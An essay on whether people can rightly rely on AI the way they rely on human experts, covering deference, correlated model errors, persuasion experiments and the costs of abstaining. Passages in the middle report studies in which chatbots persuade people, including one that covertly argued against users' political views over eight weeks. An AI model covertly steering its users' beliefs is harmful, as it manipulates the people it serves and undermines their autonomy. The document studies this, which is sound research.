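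Many of the answers people care about can be checked only by redoing the work. To confirm that a one-page summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important, someone has to read the report. To confirm that a flat is the best value in town, someone has to look at the others.

Sometimes the result comes too late or provides too little information. The woman's mother may survive surgery or die, but neither outcome would show whether the surgeon was right to put her risk of death at three in a hundred. Only a long record of similar patients could show that.

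In other fields, only an expert can recognise a good result. Nguyen gives proofs in number theory as an example. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes the same difficulty with arguments in *Are you Serious?* (2018). He reports that a bright class can keep producing objections to a philosophical argument until the teacher moves on, and that it takes long experience to tell which are fatal and which are beside the point. A beginner who has heard ten objections and ten replies still doesn't know whether any of the objections defeats the argument.

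AI can cut the time it takes to find an answer to a few seconds, but checking the answer still takes about as long as it did before. People who use AI to get many more answers will therefore check a smaller share of them, unless they also spend more time checking.

### Why more study doesn't solve the problem

One remedy is to learn enough to check more claims quickly. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) gives a reason this gets harder over time. Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly, while the amount there is to learn keeps growing. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which leaves them needing collaborators.

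Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

The age figure is the least reliable. Jones took birth dates from a public-records website that gave a unique match for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those matched were not a random sample. He also found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field. The simple version of his theory, in which more knowledge just means longer study, predicts that people in fields with more to learn start inventing later.

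Team size varied by field, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones thinks this is because people in deeper fields study for about as long as everyone else but learn a narrower part of their field. He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, and perhaps only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, did.

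The online post *against the burden of knowledge* argues that progress often removes the need to learn things. Medieval astronomers spent their lives mastering the loops that made an Earth-centred model fit the sky, but after Copernicus nobody needed to learn those loops to make further progress. The post also suggests that academic careers may be getting longer and narrower because universities and funders work badly. That explanation doesn't fit Jones's data very well, because he found larger teams among corporate and government patents too.

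A software entrepreneur doesn't need to understand chip-making, because she can buy a laptop. This is the post's best argument against the idea that accumulated knowledge must slow invention down, and it is a fair one. But she relies on people who do understand chip-making, so the example supports the view that nobody can do without delegation.

Millgram worries that specialists can no longer assess one another's work. Nguyen summarises an example from Millgram's book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), in which the case for a certain kind of shielding in a nuclear reactor may start from particle physics, move through chemistry and end with a conclusion in nuclear engineering. No one person can judge every step, so a mistake where two fields meet may go unnoticed.

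Specialists can't get round this just by listening to each other's arguments, because fields differ in what they count as a good argument. Millgram has noticed that an argument a philosopher finds elegant can look fragile to a historian, while a case the historian finds decisive can look to the philosopher like clumsy piles of evidence. Similarly, patients largely judge a doctor's bedside manner because they can't judge the advice itself.

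In *Resisting the great endarkenment* (2018), the philosopher Heather Douglas is more hopeful and would require experts to explain their judgments. Millgram replies that an explanation won't help listeners who can't tell which objections to it matter.

Outsiders can judge some fields by their results, such as whether reactors run and planes fly safely. That leaves open how far such results justify trust in experts. But Millgram is right that even experts depend on other experts, since a physicist can check claims in her own area of physics but is a layperson on almost everything else.

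### Koralus's dilemma

The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues from human limits to a dilemma about AI. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Modern life offers people more and more opportunities, and they have to deal with more questions to benefit from them.
2. Their mental capacity doesn't grow to match. People who decide everything unaided become less effective, especially if they compete with people who use AI, and may lose faith in their ability to act at all. They lose agency.
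3. To avoid this, they let AI help them choose. The AI then influences which options they consider and how those options look.
4. Whoever controls the AI can use this to steer them, so the priorities that guide their lives come less and less from themselves. They lose autonomy.
5. They can't escape by refusing AI, because it will be "too widely embedded to reject".

The fear of losing agency predates chatbots. In a 2018 discussion of specialisation, Millgram wrote that people who come to see their own decisions as worthless will soon be "just going through the motions".

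Koralus bases the fear of losing autonomy on the history of "nudges", which change what people choose without removing any option. For example, an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The evidence that nudges work is weaker than their reputation suggests. Koralus acknowledges that reliable framing effects are hard to find and that some shrink with experience. He also cites an analysis by Maier and colleagues (2022) that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

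He thinks AI could be more powerful because it could frame almost any decision, and frame it differently for each person. If everyone sees a different message, people have no shared experience to object to. They also discover some of their values by making decisions, so an assistant involved in every decision might change what they want. These are only reasons to expect an effect, but the experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions suggests that the danger is real. Nobody knows how large it would be over a lifetime.

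Koralus believes AI can resolve this dilemma if it helps people question their own views instead of steering them. A simpler solution may be to use AI for only some decisions. The dilemma is worst for someone who uses it for every decision or for none, and most people could use it for tax forms but not for deciding whom to marry.

### Krook's catch-22

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook describes a harsher choice, which he calls a catch-22. If an AI were far more intelligent than people and truly acted in their interests, they could either decide for themselves and get worse results, or follow its recommendations and give up their freedom. Koralus's dilemma comes from people being overwhelmed and from others controlling the AI, whereas Krook's would remain even if life were simple and nobody had bad intentions.

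Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a person's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father gained control over her money, work and daily schedule. Krook argues that giving an AI this kind of control would not be worth it, even if it improved people's finances, careers and relationships.

The argument rests on four assumptions: that people have autonomy and nothing can compensate for its loss, that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, that people will hand over decisions until it becomes "illogical" to make their own, and that institutions will come to resist human decisions. The first and third don't fit together well. Making one's own decisions is illogical only if results are all that count, but if nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it is logical to accept worse results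 to keep it.

Results matter more for some decisions than others. Krook's strongest case is driving, where nearly everyone wants the same thing. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A right to cause more injuries for the sake of autonomy would be hard to defend. But for the woman's mother, a "better outcome" might mean living longer or avoiding months in hospital, and an AI can't determine which is better without information about her preferences.

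Krook also moves too quickly from advice to control. Spears couldn't overrule her father, whereas someone who asks an AI for advice can ignore it. His comparison would fit if employers, insurers or courts punished people for ignoring the advice. That could happen, since doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises already risk their licences. But then people would lose their freedom because of how institutions use AI, and laws could forbid those uses.

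### Does life have to keep getting more complicated?

Koralus assumes that complexity will keep growing and that AI will probably speed it up. Jones's figures lend this only limited support, because they concern inventors, who, unlike most people, have to reach the edge of what is known. A modern car is far more complicated than one from 1920 but is easier to drive. The world's knowledge can therefore grow without giving each person more to work out.

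Some of the complexity also comes from policy, as Koralus's own history of pensions shows. Until the 1990s, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their final salary, so they had little to decide. Pension reforms and changes in finance then left them with more planning to do, and default enrolment came in partly as a remedy. Policy can sometimes make things simpler too. For example, a tax office that already knows people's wages could send them a completed return to confirm.

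Koralus also points out that simpler institutions have a drawback. The old pensions took long-term planning out of people's hands and probably left them less able to cope when the rules changed. When an institution spares people a decision, someone in the institution makes it for them. But the institution need not use an AI to make it, and a rule that applies to everyone is easier to see and contest than advice tailored to each individual.

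People can also reduce the number of choices they make. In Koralus's example, someone who has thought carefully once about what to keep in their fridge can eat whatever is there and will rarely regret it. Koralus also accepts satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. A person enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is better company elsewhere, although if someone showed them better company, it would be irrational to deny that it was better.

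These methods work best when people can set their own standard, as a tenant can when choosing a flat. A job applicant has to beat the other applicants, and if they use AI, the standard may rise for everyone. A patient cannot simplify a serious illness by declining to think about it. AI may also add complications, since a company that can draft a forty-page contract as easily as a two-page one has less reason to keep it short. Koralus's premise is therefore plausible for competitive work and for decisions that other people force on us, but much weaker for the rest of life.

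### What human limits prove

Everyone has to delegate some of their thinking because memory, time and training are limited, but not necessarily to AI. People had the same limits before computers existed, and they managed by relying on doctors, reference books, customs and each other.

We can reach the stronger conclusion only if we also show that AI does a particular task better or more cheaply than the alternatives, or that nobody else is available. One of these is often true. The surgeon may have only ten minutes for the woman's questions, while she can question a chatbot all night. But we have to argue this for each task, and the answer may change with the price of AI or the number of surgeons.

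Even with these limits, people may be able to think through the decisions they care about most without delegating them. The woman can check only 180 of the 11,000 claims, but most of the 11,000 hardly matter to her. If twenty of them in a year could change a decision as serious as the one about her mother, an hour a day gives her about eighteen hours for each.

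## Is relying on AI different from relying on human experts?

Relying on a well-tested AI system for a narrow factual question is much like relying on a human expert, and it need not threaten people's autonomy any more than seeing a doctor does. Relying on one general chatbot for most questions is different, partly because of how chatbots work and partly because a few companies supply them to hundreds of millions of people.

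The argument for treating the two alike, which we can call the parity argument, goes like this:

1. People are right to believe experts whose reasoning they can't check.
2. Someone who does this can still govern their own beliefs, as long as they have good reason to think the expert reliable.
3. In some fields, some AI systems are at least as reliable as human experts, and people can have good reason to think so.
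4. No other difference between AI and human experts affects whether people who defer to them govern their own beliefs.
5. So people can defer to those AI systems in those fields and still govern their own beliefs.

Step 3 is true of a growing number of systems. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives the example of programs that read X-rays and other scans, in some cases more accurately than doctors. Most of the dispute is about step 4, though step 2 is weaker than it looks.

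### Believing what one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) defends step 1. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer. He has never examined the evidence, but he has good reasons to think that the researchers have good reasons for believing it. He argues that this is enough to make his belief rational, even if he could never do the research himself or follow it when someone explained it. Otherwise, we would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational and say that people become less rational as their society learns more.

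Experts also rely on other experts. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. The equipment alone took about 50 person-years to make. Since nobody has time to check more than a little, Hardwig concludes that a person who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

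He does allow that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

Hardwig gives step 2 much less support. He thinks that the expert's authority undermines the layperson's intellectual autonomy, and that a rational layperson has to accept this. Whether he is right depends on what autonomy requires. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) distinguishes choosing which questions to pursue from weighing the reasons for an answer. He calls the second "autonomy in deliberation" and says its opposite is mere deference, not dependence. A person can get all her facts and arguments from others and still weigh them herself.

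By this standard, it makes little difference whether the source is human. If the woman whose mother may have a heart operation asks a chatbot for the main studies and the arguments on each side, and then weighs them, she depends on it without merely deferring. If she asks it what her mother should do and adopts the answer, she merely defers, as she would if she did the same with the surgeon.

*Epistemic Autonomy*, a University of Oxford project run with the University of Glasgow, explores the idea that autonomy is "scaffolded", meaning that people need information, tools and other people to develop and exercise self-government. Such support can count as part of governing oneself, which would make step 2 true in many cases. But the project's researchers regard deferring about values as much more troubling than deferring about facts. The woman can rely on someone else to tell her the risk of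 death, but she has less reason to rely on them to tell her how much risk is worth running.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Step 2 requires good reasons for trusting a source, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks where a layperson could get them. He thinks Hardwig makes trust sound blinder than it has to be. Suppose two surgeons disagree about the operation. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the woman could use:

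- how well each surgeon argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other specialists agree with each of them
- what people who assess surgeons think of them, including through qualifications
- whether either has an interest or bias
- how often each has been right before

Experts' interests can matter a great deal to what they conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

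He thinks a track record may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check afterwards whether a prediction was right, even if they could not have made it themselves. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. This kind of check works less well for a surgeon's estimate of one patient's risk. The other tests have limits too. For example, only a surgeon may be able to recognise that a smooth answer to an objection was a bad one.

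### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

Someone who has found a reliable source still has to decide how much weight to give her own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should pre-empt those reasons, meaning it should replace them rather than be weighed with them. The main argument for this view, as Lange sets it out, is that if a source has a better track record than you do, mixing in your own judgment will make you wrong more often.

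Suppose a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the woman answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers will differ on 34 questions, and the program will be right on 27 of those. She gets 90 right if she always follows the program, but only 80 if she tosses a coin whenever their answers differ.

But she might do better than 90 if she knew when to overrule it. If she does so on only five questions, where she has information the program lacks, and is right about four of them, she gets 93. The argument for pre-emption therefore depends on people being unable to tell when they are right to disagree, which is often but not always the case.

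Lange discusses three objections to pre-emption and thinks AI makes each of them stronger:

- **Missing information.** An authority may not have considered something that the layperson knows. A system with an excellent record encourages people to assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- **Bad authorities.** People in a corrupt community may learn to trust the wrong sources, and pre-emption tells them to set aside the doubts that could get them out. AI may also select what they see, without their noticing.
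- **Loss of understanding.** People who drop their own reasons may get nothing in exchange except a verdict.

The last objection applies more to a program that labels scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons at any length. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a user can still examine them.

Lange proposes that people treat AI output as one reason among others and add it to what they already know, but his detailed rule is closer to deference. A user should defer to a system of proven reliability unless at least one of four conditions holds: the question is outside the field in which people have tested the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Defenders of pre-emption can accept the first three, which are doubts about the source, so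 their main disagreement with Lange is over the fourth.

Suppose a hospital's program estimates the mother's risk of dying in the operation at 3 in 100, and tests have shown that the program predicts such deaths better than surgeons do. The daughter remembers that her mother stopped breathing after an anaesthetic in another country thirty years ago, but this isn't in the notes.

On Zagzebski's view, the daughter should believe that the risk is 3 in 100, because the program is better than she is at judging such risks and she may well give too much weight to a frightening memory. On Lange's view, she has evidence that the program was not given, so she should hold off on believing the estimate and ask the hospital to add that evidence. She should then accept the program's new estimate, whether it is 6 in 100 or still 3.

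A defender of pre-emption could also tell her to phone the hospital, because a verdict based on fuller notes is more reliable. The views still differ on what she should believe if the operation is tomorrow and nobody answers the phone. Lange's answer seems better, because the figure of 3 in 100 describes patients with notes like her mother's, and she knows that her mother differs from them in a way that could matter.

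But his rule doesn't specify how far above 3 she should go. People can also nearly always think of something a program may have missed, so someone who used this exception whenever she disliked an answer would lose most of the benefit of having a reliable source. Lange also says that his account protects experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for the exceptions. Staying alert would require those skills, but it gives experts little practice at the work itself.

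### What if the AI were better at nearly everything?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the principle that if a future AI's beliefs were more likely than ours to be true on most topics, we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This is the parity argument without a restriction to particular fields.

Some philosophers object that people want more than correct answers. Following Aristotle, they think living well consists partly in using one's own judgment, which takes practice. A compromise called "epistemic heed" is meant to preserve both accuracy and the practice of judgment. Under this approach, people should reason for themselves as much as they can, then compare their conclusion with the AI's, try to understand any difference, and give the AI's view serious weight. Supporters compare this to going for a run even though a car would be faster,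 since speed isn't the point of running.

Heed is a sensible way to keep practising, but it doesn't settle what to believe when the two conclusions still differ. If the woman accepts the AI's conclusion whenever the AI is clearly superior, she ends up with the same beliefs as someone who simply deferred, and takes longer to reach them. She gains practice and some understanding, which are worth having for a decision about her mother, but she doesn't have time to do this for the thousands of other claims she accepts in a year.

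### Hidden reasoning

Hardwig's argument is meant for situations where people can't follow the reasoning they rely on. Critics of step 4 often point out that nobody can fully see how an AI system reaches its answers, but most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning either.

A better version of the objection starts from his claim that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The patient trusts the surgeon, who trusts the researchers, who counted the deaths. A chatbot that summarises a study correctly is one more link in the chain. But when a program finds tumours in scans, there may be nobody at the end who knows why the program flagged a particular scan. People instead rely on a test showing that the program is usually right. We trust thermometers for a similar reason, and this is reasonable as long as the tests covered cases like the present one.

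AI can be easier to test than a human expert. A hospital can run a program on ten thousand old scans with known outcomes, but no radiologist would take a test that long. However, the results apply only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace a month later.

AI gives users less warning than human experts do that an answer may be wrong. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a weak sign that someone has mastered a subject, and warns that a practised debater can fake mastery this way. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so this sign doesn't help users judge its answers.

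*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratories, proposes that trustworthy AI should have demonstrable competence, be open to falsification, and show good intellectual conduct. This seems right, but an ordinary user can check very little of it herself and would have to rely on testers, just as patients rely on the examiners who test doctors.

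### Errors shared by millions

A second opinion is useful only if the second expert could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the operation would lengthen the mother's life. When expert X believes H, the weight of that evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When expert Y agrees, we multiply this by a second ratio:

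P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y always copies X, both parts of the second ratio are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to copy X whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose each surgeon accepts H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the woman starts out 50% confident in H. One surgeon's support raises her confidence to 80%, and an independent second surgeon's raises it to 94%. Suppose instead that she consults two chatbots that are about as accurate as the surgeons, but the second agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. The second chatbot's agreement raises her confidence only from 80% to about 81%.

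There is some evidence that chatbots resemble each other in this way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions that had since been settled. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper's possible explanations include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

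These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each error is the forecast minus what happened, so a surprising event pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction, and good human forecasters' errors would show some correlation too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected, and that changing this expectation can drastically change the conclusions. Human experts also share teachers and textbooks, and Goldman thinks they influence each other so often that a layperson shouldn't assume they are independent.

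Shared errors can do harm even if the AI is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judges who make more random mistakes.

If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same program, and it makes this mistake only 10% of the time, each employer chooses better than before, but all ten reject the same one in ten good applicants.

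The small number of suppliers makes this worse. A surgeon's false belief affects that surgeon's patients, but a company that changes a chatbot with a billion users can change the answers all of them get on the same day. The company can also correct a mistake everywhere at once, which the medical profession can't do.

### Accountability and reach

A surgeon who gives patients careless estimates can lose her licence or face a lawsuit, which gives patients a reason to trust her even if they don't understand medicine. A chatbot faces no such penalties, and the company behind it faces them only if the law holds it responsible for bad answers and users can show that an answer harmed them. The law already holds makers of drugs and aircraft responsible for their products, and nothing about AI rules out the same arrangement. The lack of accountability is therefore a reason to change the law rather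 than a permanent difference between AI and human experts.

A human parallel is harder to find for the range of subjects that one chatbot covers. Marchal and colleagues expect future AI systems to act as scientists, historians, journalists, archivists, teachers and companions. No human expert does all of these jobs. This breadth weakens people's defences in at least two ways.

First, they may not notice when a question falls outside what the system handles reliably. If the woman asks her mother's surgeon about inheritance tax, the surgeon will probably send her to an accountant. A chatbot will answer questions about surgery and tax in the same style, and a good record on one is little evidence that it is reliable on the other.

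Second, she loses sources that could correct one another. If her doctor, accountant and newspaper are separate, a bias in one affects only part of her life, and she may learn of it from another. A chatbot that replaces all three can bring the same bias to all three areas. She can still consult other sources, but some of what they tell her will also come from AI. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Her doctor may also have consulted the same model she uses.

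Hardwig wrote that he could choose where to be intellectually autonomous. The division of labour among human experts used to settle part of this choice for people. Those who use a chatbot can still choose, but they have to do so deliberately.

### Persuasion by an interested party

Human advisers also have interests, as the cancer drug studies show. AI would be a greater danger only if it were more persuasive than people, or if its owners could use it to persuade without anyone noticing. Two sets of experiments from 2026 test these possibilities.

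*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In one study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than that.

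AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). These results cast doubt on Goldman's first test, in which laypeople judge experts by how they argue.

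Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid to discuss politics, which few people would otherwise do with a chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had a normal chatbot. At the end, some of these users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their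 minds.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Likely range of that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a scale of three questions (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, but the shift on the three-question scale was barely statistically significant. Covert persuasion therefore probably had a tiny effect.

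One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the topic mentioned, even though the researchers had added features that steered people towards economic issues. The arguments also had little effect on users who did see them, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

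This is good evidence that a company can't easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. It is less reassuring about subjects that people raise themselves. Anthropic's study of its own chatbot found that users ask it what to do about relationships and health. A company that wanted to influence those choices would not have to bring up the subject, because the user would already have done so and would want a full answer. Such a conversation might work more like the open one in the experiment, except that the user would think the advice was neutral. Neither experiment tested this, but the biased writing assistant that shifted people's opinions about social media suggests that it could work.

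Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if everybody had equal access to persuasive AI, suppliers would gain power because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Velez and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Auditing what thousands of doctors tell their patients in private would be much harder.

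### Could AI be part of the person who uses it?

A more radical reply to the critics is that reliance on AI needn't be reliance on someone else. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the body. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who always carries a notebook and looks up addresses in it. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, they saw no good reason to exclude it from his mind. By the same reasoning, a reliable AI that someone always has with them could be part of that person's mind, and using it would reduce their autonomy no more than remembering does.

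Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, defend a version of this idea. They want designers to treat a person and an AI as one thinking system in which each constrains the other and the person sets the goals and makes the value judgments. They accept that AI takes over more of the thinking than older tools did, but think the danger lies in handing it over without structure, such as requirements for AI to justify its claims and signal its uncertainty.

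Otto's notebook differs most from a chatbot in where its contents come from. Otto wrote the entries himself, or at least accepted them when he copied them down. The woman hasn't accepted a chatbot's answer before she reads it, and a company can change what the chatbot will answer tomorrow. If the chatbot really were part of her mind, the company could alter her mind without asking her, which would make the question of who controls the AI more urgent.

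Counting a tool as part of the mind doesn't remove the dependence either. If someone stole Otto's notebook, he couldn't find the address, whether we called the notebook a tool or part of his mind. The idea works best for systems that users control and can inspect, and that nobody else can change, such as a model running on their own computer.

### Which differences come from AI itself?

Some differences between relying on AI and relying on human experts come from AI itself, and others come from its current suppliers. To separate them, suppose that independent public bodies with no commercial or political interests ran many AI systems, that outsiders could inspect these systems, and that the law held someone liable for harmful errors.

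| Difference from human experts | Would it remain? |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden reasoning and poor warning signs | Yes, until the technology improves |
| Errors shared by millions | Partly, because rival systems might still learn from the same texts |
| Few suppliers | No |
| Missing accountability | No |
| Reach across every subject | Yes, unless people used separate systems for separate subjects |
| Interested persuasion | The interest would go, but the ability to persuade would remain |

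Step 4 of the parity argument is therefore close to true for a hospital program that does one job, has passed independent tests, and is supervised by a doctor who is responsible for the result, but it is false for a general chatbot controlled by one company and consulted about nearly everything. Better laws and more competition could remove much of the difference between the two, but users would still have to notice when a fluent answer was wrong, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that most people can't.

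## Can anyone do without AI entirely, and what would it cost?

Most people could stop using AI themselves, but almost everyone would still have to rely on other people who use it. How much is lost by stopping depends on the task. The loss is small for many private decisions and larger for a working programmer, and when a doctor stops using AI, the loss may fall on patients.

### What total abstention rules out

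Giving up AI entirely takes more than avoiding chatbots, because companies build AI into many other products. Phones use it to complete people's sentences, and search engines put an AI-written answer above the links.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in the summer of 2025. About 80% had used a chatbot in the past year, but 94% had used machine translation, which is also AI. So at least two-thirds of those who hadn't used a chatbot had used machine translation. People who use no AI at all are therefore much rarer than people who don't use chatbots.

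Giving up machine translation would be inconvenient and do little for anyone's autonomy. It matters more when a program weighs reasons or puts a conclusion into words for someone. People can avoid most such uses by not opening a chatbot and by ignoring or blocking AI answers in search results.

### Relying on people who use AI

Indirect dependence is much harder to avoid. Recent surveys suggest that most professionals now use AI at work:

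- **Doctors.** The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81%, but that includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. The share who actually use at least one is 72%.
- **Lawyers.** Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 lawyers. A survey from the previous autumn, which LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) describes, put the share at nearly 70% of 1,300 legal professionals. The company behind it sells software to law firms.
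- **Scientists.** In a poll of 1,907 researchers that the journal Nature published in June 2026, 66% used AI tools in their research at least occasionally, and 25% used them every day.
- **Programmers.** Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered a survey in April. At work, 59% used AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, and another 16% used only simpler AI tools.

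Respondents to these surveys were mostly self-selected, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Usage may also be levelling off among programmers. It rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), but 21% of respondents in April 2026 used no AI at work, compared with 14% in the 2025 survey. The April survey was much smaller and may have reached different people, so this is weak evidence that use is falling. In all four professions, though, users clearly outnumber non-users.

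People also rely on AI through the institutions they use. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anyone who uses Google's maps or email therefore relies on work that AI did. This probably threatens autonomy less than relying on AI for advice, because using a map that AI helped code doesn't affect what someone thinks about a decision such as whether to have an operation.

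### The chance of avoiding AI altogether

Suppose 70% of professional advisers use AI. The woman whose mother may have a heart operation consults five of them independently: a surgeon, a cardiologist, a family doctor, a pharmacist and a lawyer. Each has a 30% chance of not using AI, so the chance that none of them does is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

or about 0.2%. If the true share of users is 66%, as among Nature's scientists, the chance rises to about 0.5%. If it is 83%, as among Bloomberg Law's lawyers, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

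The calculation assumes that one adviser's habits are unrelated to another's. If all five worked for one organisation that either gave AI to everyone or banned it, the chance that none used it could be as high as 30%. She could also look for advisers who don't use AI, but then she could infer little from the average for their profession.

A bigger limitation is that an adviser who uses AI may not have used it on her question. Only 17% of the doctors in the American Medical Association survey used AI to assist with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarise medical research. If she asked five doctors, the chance that none used AI for anything would be about 0.2%, but the chance that none used it for diagnosis would be about 39% (0.83 to the fifth power).

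That may not last. The share using AI for diagnosis was 12% in 2024, and the share using it for research summaries has tripled since then.

### What an abstainer still controls

Koralus is right that people who refuse AI still depend on it indirectly. Abstaining can still be worthwhile, because direct and indirect use carry different risks.

If the woman never uses AI herself, she still practises weighing arguments and wording difficult letters, so she keeps those skills and keeps finding out that she can manage alone. This is true even if her surgeon uses AI.

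She is less well protected against steering. If the surgeon reads an AI summary that favours operating, he may pass that bias on to her. She may even find it harder to notice than a chatbot user would, because she hears it from a person she trusts. She also can't check the program behind the surgeon's estimate, and she may not know he used one.

She can ask her advisers whether they used AI and what they would have said without it. People don't always volunteer that they use it. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so. Doctors may be no more open with their patients. Even an honest surgeon may not know whether AI wrote part of an article he read last month.

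She can also still take the last step herself, comparing what her advisers say and making up her own mind, even if everyone else uses AI.

Abstainers also benefit from their indirect dependence on AI. A woman may never have opened a chatbot, but her family still benefits if the hospital's AI program spots a problem on her mother's scan. One person therefore loses less by abstaining in a society that uses AI than they would if everyone abstained.

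### Who abstains, and why

Many people who don't use AI never decided against it. Of the 373 people in the Italian survey who didn't use chatbots, 59.5% were deliberate non-users, who preferred to do without them or saw no use for them. The other 40.5% didn't know chatbots existed or didn't know how to use them. Of that second group, 70.2% said help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start.

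Even in the deliberate group, only 31.9% (about 71 people, or 4% of everyone surveyed) said they had no interest in using chatbots in future. Some of the others may not have found a use for chatbots yet.

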